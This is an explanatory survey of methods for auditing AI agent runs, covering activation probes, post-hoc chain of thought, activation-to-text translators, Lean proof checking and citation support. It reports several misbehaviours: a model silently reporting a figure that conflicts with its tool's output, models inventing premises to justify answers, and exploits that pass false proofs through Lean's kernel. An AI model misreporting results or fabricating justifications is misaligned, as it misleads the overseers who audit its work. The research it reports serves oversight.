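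Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested whether a model's activations show that it needs a tool. They counted a tool as necessary for a task if the model failed without one. Across six models, a probe used the activations to predict whether a tool was necessary before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96. Yet the models often called tools they did not need. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

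The paper's title claims more than this result shows. The probe may have detected how hard a question looked and learned from the labelled examples how difficulty relates to failure. However, it still worked among tasks in the same difficulty band, with AUCs of at least 0.83. When the researchers used its prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The models therefore contained useful information that they had not fully used on their own.

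### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Three 2026 studies looked for the point in a model's reasoning where its answer becomes fixed. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They tried to predict each model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The table averages their results over the five models.

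| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and more often than random pushes did. The models then wrote reasoning to support the new answer. One model pushed towards "yes" justified its answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. The intervention seldom changed the answer when Cox and colleagues repeated it on a model trained to reason at length.

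In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They predicted the final answer at successive points in the reasoning by using a probe, by cutting off the reasoning and forcing an answer, and by asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated an answer. They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer predicts the final answer well before the text indicates one.

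The gap between the probe and the text monitor was large on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the two rose as the reasoning went on, with a score near zero meaning they rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, while GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe predicted its final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start.

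Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and measured the models' confidence in an answer. They used mathematics, logic and science questions and kept only cases in which the reasoning had helped. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The jump was a median of 4.6 times as large as the next-largest rise. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. They found that model family affected its position more than the task did, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty.

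*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar mismatch across nine models and seven sets of questions. On average, the points at which the answer settled internally and appeared in the text aligned on only 61.9% of steps.

### Whether an early answer means the reasoning was for show

A model's answer can become readable from its internal activity before the model finishes writing. In some cases, the evidence supports the conclusion that everything written after that point is for show, but the inference has several gaps.

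An answer that can be read from a model's activations may not be one the model has settled on. The tool-call probes showed that activations can contain information that a model fails to act on. For the sports questions in the table, the final answer was fairly predictable before any reasoning, with an AUC of 0.91, yet the reasoning still raised accuracy by more than nine points. An AUC at that level leaves room for the reasoning to change many answers.

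Later steps can also correct an early answer. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, the question was about Python 3, but the probe predicted an answer that was right only for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Across runs, expressions of doubt or sudden realisation were about twice as common per step when the probe's confidence did not stay high throughout. This suggests that these expressions often reflect real uncertainty.

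Later steps may have been a real check even if removing them does not change the answer. If the invoice agent added the amounts again and got the same total, removing the second sum would not change the answer, but it could have if the first total had been wrong. To test this, a researcher would have to plant an error in the first sum and see whether the agent caught it.

In a related experiment on competition mathematics, Scalena and colleagues randomly altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The table gives the share of runs that kept their original answer.

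| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but 28% of answers changed when half the later numbers were wrong, so the later text also had an effect. The comparison is also biased towards finding a boundary between the two, because the researchers removed all later text when they altered the earlier numbers, which left the model no chance to detect the errors.

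A strong case that reasoning is for show needs three findings about the same run: the answer can be read from early activations, changing those activations changes the answer, and changing the later reasoning does not. Cox and colleagues came closest to testing all three, though across sets of questions rather than within single runs, and their results were mixed. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers on the anachronisms task, even though those answers could be read almost perfectly in advance. A model can therefore keep its early answer when the reasoning is removed but change it when the reasoning supports a different one.

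Reasoning written after the decision can still be valid, but the model may have invented a premise to support a wrong answer. If there is evidence that the model decided before writing its reasoning, an auditor has good reason to check the premises against the contract and the invoices.

### Translating activations into text

Probes answer only the questions that researchers train them to answer. Some newer methods produce an open-ended description instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from that text alone. Training rewards a low reconstruction error:

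error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The reconstruction will fail unless the text carries information about the activations. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported the first of these claims. The translations referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. Comparing the tool's output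 with the model's answer would have shown an auditor the mismatch, but not the reason for it.

The translation itself needs checking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers cannot compare a translation with the truth. Instead, they measure how well the activation can be reconstructed from the translation, which is an imperfect substitute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translations make false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce that rate. For example, a translation might correctly indicate that a passage concerns Korean historical records but name a source the passage never mentions. On average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

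The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They based these rules on claims about the input, which can be checked, so the rules may not hold for claims about the model's thinking. The researchers also tested whether the verbaliser and reconstructor shared a private code by paraphrasing the text, reordering it and translating it into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is evidence against such a code.

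Suppose a translation from the invoice run read "the user distrusts this supplier". That remark is in the model's input, so it could appear in the activations even if it didn't affect the verdict. To test whether it did, an auditor could change "distrusts" to "trusts" in the translation, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations during the run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar edit when Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because its instructions rewarded them, although the user had asked for an odd one. After they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, the model gave odd numbers more often. In another test, a similar edit changed the rhyme in a poem only about half the time.

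A simpler method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an intermediate layer makes the model more likely to write. Its output can include misleading words, some of which are filtered out in a version that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on such readouts to separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning. It averaged about 74% on five data sets, where guessing would give 50% and the best alternative for each model reached about 65%. The classifier learned from reasoning already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so any errors in those labels carry over to its results.

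### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

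According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic now bases monitors for its deployed models on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

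### What access an outside auditor would need

Investigators do not yet use these methods routinely, even after serious incidents. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report on the attack on Hugging Face and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Henry also points out that the tools for studying such long runs are still at an early stage.

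To use a trained probe, an auditor needs only the activations from the run. For a model with 50 layers and 5,000 activations per layer, saving all of them at two bytes per number takes about half a megabyte per token, or 5 gigabytes for a run of 10,000 tokens. The auditor can instead recompute them, apart from small rounding differences, by feeding the recorded text through the same weights. This requires the full text, including the raw reasoning, because a summary would produce different activations.

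The other methods require more access. To intervene, the auditor must be able to change activations while the model runs. Attribution graphs also require a replacement model, and translations require a verbaliser, each trained for the model being audited. If the developer doesn't supply these, training them takes a great deal of computation. An auditor can do all of this independently with an open-weight model.

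The developer of a hosted model could let auditors work on its premises or run their tests through a restricted interface, without releasing the weights. The auditors would still need to choose the tests and have evidence that the weights they examined were the ones used in the run. If the developer ran its own probe and reported finding nothing, the auditors would have to take the developer's word for it.

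## Steps that can be checked without trusting the model

An auditor can check some steps of a run without the developer's help or any access to the model. Anyone with the 12 invoices can check whether they add up to €262,400. A step is verifiable if some procedure can establish whether it is correct without relying on the model that wrote it.

Many results are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right, even if the person who supplied them was guessing or trying to deceive. Proofs can also be checked without trusting their source. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so its validity depends only on its content. A valid proof from a model that often makes things up is therefore as good as the same proof from a careful mathematician.

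For the same reason, an auditor can't tell from an argument's validity why the model chose it. In the harder version of the invoice question, the supplier is over the cap if the cap applies to the invoice date, and within it if the cap applies to the date of the work. Both arguments are valid, so checking the steps wouldn't show whether the employee's remark about overcharging had led the agent to prefer the first. The auditor could still judge the premise about dates on its merits.

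There are three main ways to check a step, and each requires trust in something other than the model that wrote it.

| Method | Procedure | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The model writes a program and ordinary software runs it | The software, the data and the program's fit to the question |
| Formal proof | The model writes a proof in a formal language and a small program checks every inference | The checker, the axioms and the formal statement |
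| Grading | Another model reads the step and judges it | The grader |

### Running a program

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of the first method. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a symbolic program, which a solver then ran to produce the answer. The answer therefore follows from the program, but the model still writes the program.

The agent's program in the invoice run could be as short as this:

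```
total = sum(invoice_amounts)
excess = total - 250000
```

An auditor can check the calculation by running the program from the trace on another computer, using the 12 amounts from the database, and comparing the results. The model can't miscopy the amounts if the harness passes them straight from the database to the program. Rerunning the program establishes what it computes, but the auditor relies on the harness's record to establish that it originally ran.

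Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four small models to write all their reasoning in executable form. Each model produces a graph in which every node is a number or an operation on earlier nodes, and software computes the answer from the graph. The table gives the average share of correct answers after training on these graphs and after two kinds of training on ordinary text.

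| Problems | Executed graphs | Text, trained on worked examples | Text, trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems with redefined arithmetic (GSM8k+) | 35% | 24% | 8% |
| Generated word problems (iGSM) | 59% | 49% | 32% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19% | 40% | 61% |

The software carried out every valid graph exactly, so the errors came from graphs that were malformed or set up the problem wrongly. On the altered school problems, the models made one of these errors 65% of the time. Graphs did much worse than text on competition mathematics, probably because many of those problems need algebra or geometry that is hard to express as a list of operations. Senatorov and colleagues found signs that many of the MATH problems were in the models' training data, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. The models had only two to four billion weights.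 Larger ones would make fewer mistakes, but running their graphs would not detect the rest.

### The formalisation gap

Suppose the supplier had also issued a €15,000 credit note in November 2025 for faulty work. The net charge would be €247,400, which is within the €250,000 cap. The program would still correctly calculate that the invoices total €262,400 and exceed the cap, but that wouldn't answer the employee's question, which was whether the supplier had charged more than the contract allows.

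The formalisation gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what a person meant by it. Neither rerunning the program nor proving that it adds correctly would reveal the gap. Someone has to read clause 7 and decide whether credit notes count. The database query may have retrieved only invoices, which would hide the question.

A translation into code or logic may fail to run, or it may run but mean the wrong thing. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) measures these two failures separately, as earlier work typically does. Errors that stop a translation from running are common but easy to notice. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) reports that the two most frequent for a small Qwen model were unexpected symbols and relations with the wrong number of arguments, such as writing "charged(supplier)" after defining "charged(supplier, amount)". The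 paper also found that plain chain-of-thought reasoning was more accurate than translating the problem for a solver.

The rate of such errors depends heavily on the formal language. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B made syntax errors in 11.1% of tasks when writing for SymPy, a mathematics library, and in 33.3% when writing for CPMpy, a library for constraint problems. Prompting it to reason first raised these rates to 50.0% and 83.3%. All the rates are multiples of one eighteenth, so the test was probably small.

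### Translations that correct the mistake

A translation that runs but changes the meaning is more dangerous to an auditor than one that fails to run, because the auditor may receive a proof of something the agent never wrote. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three such changes.

| Change | What the agent wrote | What the translation states |
|---|---|---|
| Error induction: a correct step becomes false | The invoices exceed the cap | The cap exceeds the invoices |
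| Silent correction: a wrong step becomes true | The invoices are €13,400 over the cap | The invoices are €12,400 over the cap |
| Semantic drift: the step stays true or false but its meaning changes | The invoices exceed the cap | The invoices exceed zero |

Silent correction defeats the purpose of the check, because the proof checker will approve the corrected statement and the agent's mistake will go unnoticed. To measure it, Cornish and colleagues took steps from mathematical reasoning that people had marked as valid and altered each one so that it was probably wrong. They had eight systems translate both versions into Lean, a formal language, and used a prover to look for a proof or a refutation of each translation. They then combined the failures into one score:

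lower bound on unfaithfulness = ½ FNR + ½ FPR + AFFR

FNR is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refuted, FPR is the share of altered steps whose translation it proved, and AFFR is the share of all steps that the system failed to translate. With invented rates of 5%, 20% and 3%, the score would be 5%/2 + 20%/2 + 3%, or 15.5%. The true rate may be higher, because the prover can fail to prove or refute a statement and the method can't detect semantic drift.

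All four systems trained specifically for translation often turned wrong steps into true statements, and those best at translating correct steps did this most. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it significantly less. One likely reason is that specialised systems learn mainly from true statements.

In one case, the researchers changed a number in a problem containing the equation 3ˣ = 5, which made the stated conclusion wrong. A specialised system called Kimina then declared x to be a whole number, although it had correctly treated x as a real number in the original. No whole number satisfies the equation, and any statement can be proved from an impossible premise, so the wrong conclusion became provable.

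*SymDiag* (2026) tries to detect translation errors by translating each step twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly. If the two versions differ greatly, the error is probably in the translation rather than the reasoning. But both versions could leave out credit notes, since the agent's own text never mentions them.

### Checking a chain of thought with a solver

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply translation to whole chains of thought outside mathematics. A language model turns each step into a logical formula, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what the system has already established. For the invoice answer, the process could go like this:

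1. The model translates "the cap for 2025 is €250,000". Nothing is established yet, so it looks for a supporting premise and finds clause 7.
2. It translates "the invoices total €262,400" and finds support in the program's output.
3. It translates "the supplier charged more than the cap". The solver can't derive this, because nothing connects the invoice total to the amount charged.
4. The model proposes a missing premise: "the amount charged in a year is the total of that year's invoices".
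5. The solver confirms that the step now follows, and the system adds the premise to a list for the reader.

That list is the most useful part for an auditor, who can see from it that the conclusion leaves out credit notes. If the system finds no suitable premise, it marks the step as ungrounded. It also marks steps that contradict earlier ones and steps it can't translate.

The table gives the results for reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

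| Questions | Correct answers | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

Answers with approved reasoning were more often right, though only slightly so for biomedical questions. But many correct answers came with reasoning that failed the check, including about five in six on tax law. Most failures were due to ungrounded steps rather than failed translations. When Feng and colleagues told the model what was wrong and let it revise its reasoning, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but the rate of translation failures hardly changed. The researchers checked whether the final answers were correct, but not whether the translations were, so these figures don't show how often an approved formula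 misrepresented the sentence it came from.

Feng and colleagues' worked example contains an error of this kind. The system has the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, so Charlie, who was born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that the premise would contradict the claim that Charlie is at most 15, but someone who is at most 18 could also be at most 15. The solver should report the claim as ungrounded unless it also has a premise about the minimum age.

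Another model judges whether each premise is acceptable. For tax law, it accepted 93.5% of the premises drawn from the source text and 83.9% of those drawn from common sense. The solver's part of the check is rigorous, but the premises and translations still depend on models.

*NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) also proposes formal checks for answers based on a given text. It points out that many tests of faithfulness only check whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer, not whether the steps are supported.

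### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics has the most demanding form of verification. In Lean, people write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explain that the kernel is trusted but the proofs it checks are not. Even a very unreliable system can therefore write the proof, since the kernel should reject anything that doesn't follow.

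Lean's reference manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it does | A problem it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Confirm that the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem | An unfinished proof |
| List of axioms | Shows every assumption the proof rests on | An unproved placeholder in an imported file |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Code that added a theorem without checking it |
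| comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy | Code that changed what the statement means |

The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and the first two checks are not enough for such proofs. Even after all four checks, the auditor still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the comparator and its isolation from the rest of the computer, and the person who wrote the trusted statement.

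That trust has limits, although the known failures are individual bugs and don't establish an error rate. On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that could make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and it didn't affect the comparator. Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed a second flaw, which could also get past the comparator. The independent kernel nanoda didn't have the second flaw, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that flaw, built a proof that got past both kernels by also exploiting an unrelated bug in nanoda.

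Checking a proof with several independent kernels still makes a false proof harder to construct, because it has to exploit a flaw in each of them. Lean (2026) lists several kernels written in different programming languages and runs a site where anyone can submit another.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated another way to get an invalid proof past Lean's editor, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean can let a proof rely on the result of compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. For one unusual request to cut up a piece of text, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's logical definition returned nothing. The company used this contradiction to write a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, though the theorem had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The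 editor showed tick marks for the proof, but the list of axioms included an extra one for the compiled code, which an auditor who checked the list would have noticed.

### Two very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. According to Anthropic, the proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

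About 7% of the proof's non-boilerplate lines come from earlier attempts in which the agents lost track of the project. These lines don't weaken the proof, because the kernel checks only whether each inference follows.

Checking a proof of this size still takes computing resources. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that his own computer ran out of memory. He could not confirm that the proof compiled until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

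In October, Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems and many minor ones in the published arguments. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, used an alternative route. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) states that the theorem is true although its proof was wrong. A failed check is therefore evidence against an argument, but the conclusion may still be true.

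The two theorems differ greatly in how easily a person can check that the formal statement is the right one. Fermat's fits on one line, but Buzzard gives a version that looks correct and is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that those definitions are right. A definition that left out a real group would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but the theorem could still be proved if a definition were too broad, because that would make it weaker.

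A reader can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than it did.

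### Everyday tasks with precise specifications

Most of an agent's work has no agreed formal statement. Where one exists, it usually covers only part of what the user wants.

| Task | What software could verify | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sort customer records | The output is in order and contains the same records as the input | Whether the user wanted this order |
| Plan a hospital rota | Every shift has a nurse and nobody exceeds the limit on hours | Whether the rota is fair |
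| Calculate a tax bill | The amount follows from the rates and the declared income | Whether a payment counts as income |
| Check a supplier's invoices | The total and the difference from the cap | Whether to deduct credit notes |
| Summarise a meeting | Names and dates appear in the transcript | Whether the summary leaves out the main point |

Even sorting is easy to specify badly. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes every record satisfies it, because an empty list is in order.

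Formal checking is best suited to tasks where many people rely on the same specification, as with tax rates or the software that protects a payment system, because it is then worth having experts examine the specification closely. A question that one employee asks once rarely justifies this effort. Models can now write both the formal statement and the proof, which greatly reduces the work, but a person then has to check the statement. For the invoice question, reading one line such as "the amount charged equals the total of the invoices" takes less effort than reviewing the whole run and is more likely to reveal the missing credit note.

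### Letting another model grade the steps

An auditor could check a step such as "credit notes do not reduce the amount charged under clause 7" by asking another model to read the contract and judge the step. That model receives the question, the evidence and the reasoning so far, and marks the step as right, wrong or doubtful.

This method developed from process supervision, which OpenAI researchers popularised in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People marked individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and a model learned to predict their marks. A grader trained only on final answers can reward a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, whereas a grader trained on steps can learn to mark the first mistake as wrong.

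Grading by a model works on ordinary language, so it needs no translation and covers steps that no solver can handle. But readers must then trust the grader instead of the model that wrote the steps. Cornish and colleagues warn that model judges offer no guarantee of accuracy and can miss subtle errors. Results from related tasks support this: most of the hint mentions that Zaman and Srivastava's judge reported were not real, and the panel of models in Gurram's experiment missed most of the increase in wrong answers. Grading a step may well be easier than either task when the grader has all the evidence.

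Small error rates also add up over a long chain of steps. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of valid steps and its errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of flagging at least one step in a valid 20-step chain. A reviewer who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore them. Making the grader more lenient would reduce false alarms but let more faulty steps through.

Before relying on a grader, an auditor can measure its error rates by planting mistakes in reasoning from the same kind of task. The grader should also give a reason that a person can check. For example, if the reason is "Under clause 9, credits reduce the annual total," the auditor can check it by reading clause 9, regardless of how the grader produced it.

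### Answers that ignore their own steps

A model can write correct steps and then give an answer that doesn't follow from them. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answers depend on intermediate structures such as checklists, using tasks in which the structure determines the answer exactly. When grading a chemistry exam, for example, a model marks each item in a list as present or absent, and the items have fixed weights that add up to the grade.

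The researchers let the model fill in the structure and answer. They then edited the structure and asked for a new answer to the same question. They corrected the list if the model had wrongly marked an item as absent, and introduced an error if the list was right. In both cases, a model that relied on the list would change the grade to match.

On three of the four tasks, the answer matched the model's own structure before the edit more often than it matched both before and after, by an average of around 18 to 23 percentage points across 12 open-weight models. Results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, varied widely.

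| Task | Answer matched before the edit | Answer matched before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grade chemistry answers from a list of items | 83% | 70% |
| Check a claim through yes-or-no questions | 45% | 10% |
| Check a statement against a table with a database query | 66% | 56% |
| Predict a program's output from a record of its steps | 74% | 16% |

The last row probably reflects the model's skill at reading code. It could work out the output from the program itself, without the edited record. Ignoring a false record can be sensible, but it means the record did not determine the answer. Models also generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, which is a problem for human oversight. A teacher who fixed one item on the list could therefore still get the old grade.

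Telling the models that the structure had priority over everything else produced small, inconsistent improvements. Further training to follow the edits helped more on some tasks. On the claim-checking task, however, Qwen3-8B's rate barely changed, from 31% to 29%, while its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.

When Somov and colleagues had the model pass the structure to a tool that calculated the answer, the gap fell below three percentage points in most combinations of model and task. Part of the improvement is by design, since the tool's output counted as the answer and the model could no longer replace it. The smallest models still sometimes passed the wrong list to the tool.

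The tests covered open-weight models with their built-in reasoning switched off, so the rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, but the remedy doesn't depend on the rates. In the invoice run, the harness could insert the program's result of €12,400 into the answer so that the model couldn't report a different figure. The model would still select which documents the program adds up.

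## Whether a cited source supports the claim

A source supports a claim if its content confirms the claim. If the harness inserts the program's result into the answer, an auditor knows that the €12,400 came from the program. But the answer also cites clause 7 for the cap, and the auditor has to read the contract to check that citation.

### Support, existence, truth and reliability

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. The truth of the claim is a separate question. The invoice agent could get any one of these four wrong without getting the others wrong.

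| Problem | What the agent writes | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The reference does not exist | The cap is €250,000 (clause 31) | The contract has only 14 clauses, and clause 7 sets this cap |
| The source does not support the claim | The cap is €250,000 (clause 3) | Clause 3 sets payment dates |
| The source supports a false claim | The cap is €250,000 (clause 7) | Clause 7 sets this cap, but a later amendment raised it to €270,000 |
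| The source is unreliable | The cap is €300,000 (supplier's email) | The email gives this figure, but only the signed contract can set the cap |

A source can also support only part of a claim. Suppose clause 7 reads, "The supplier's charges for 2025 shall not exceed €250,000. This limit excludes value-added tax." The agent writes that the supplier's invoices may not exceed €250,000, and cites the clause. The clause supports the amount and the year, but not the comparison with invoices that include tax. If the invoices total €262,400 including tax at 20%, the charges before tax were €262,400 / 1.2, or about €218,667, which is well under the cap. A reader who opened the clause and saw "€250,000" could easily miss that the limit excludes tax.

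Support does not depend on whether the agent used the clause to reach its answer, since it could have added the citation afterwards.

### Citation precision and recall

To measure support, an evaluator splits an answer into claims, sets aside those that need no source, and judges the rest against the sources cited for them. Two scores summarise the result:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / claims that need a source

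citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe recall as the standard measure of citation quality. Here is how both scores work for an answer with five claims:

| Claim | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier's 2025 invoices may not exceed €250,000 | Clause 7 | Partly, because the cap excludes tax |
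| 2. The supplier sent 12 invoices in 2025 | Database result | Yes |
| 3. The invoices total €262,400 | Program output | Yes |
| 4. The supplier must repay any excess | Clause 8 | No, clause 8 covers delivery |
| 5. The invoices are €12,400 over the cap | None | No source given |

If the evaluator requires full support, only claims 2 and 3 pass. Recall is then 2/5 (40%) and precision is 2/4 (50%). If partial support is enough, recall rises to 3/5 (60%) and precision to 3/4 (75%). An evaluator might also decide that claim 5 needs no source because it follows from claims 1 and 3, which would raise recall under the full-support rule to 2/4 (50%). Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same rules.

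The two scores penalise different faults. If the agent also cited clause 7 for the invoice total, strict precision would fall to 2/5 and recall would stay the same. If it instead deleted its citations to clauses 7 and 8, precision would rise to 100%, although the sources would support no more of the answer than before.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

Long reports contain so many claims that most audits use a language model as the judge. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, needed about 80,000 judgements of whether a web page supported a statement. They had people make 100 such judgements, which correlated with the model's at 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement), a level they call moderate.

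Hirsch and colleagues used a harder test, in which people and the automatic method chose among six labels for each of 50 sentences. The method matched the people's final label for 76% of the sentences. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62 between the method and the final label, compared with 0.71 between two people working independently.

Some of the disagreement therefore comes from unclear cases rather than poor judging. Still, a gap of a few percentage points between two systems may be due to the judge. An auditor who needs to know whether a source supports a particular claim should read the source.

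### From search engines to news answers

Early studies found that AI-generated answers often lacked full support from their citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The same year, Tianyu Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark that computes both measures automatically. On one set of questions that called for long answers, even the best models lacked complete citation support about half the time.

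In 2025, Wu and colleagues used a system called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources that models cite support the models' medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, they found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model could retrieve documents.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers, and missing, misleading or wrong attribution in 31%. Library Learning Space reports that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, largely because of poor sourcing.

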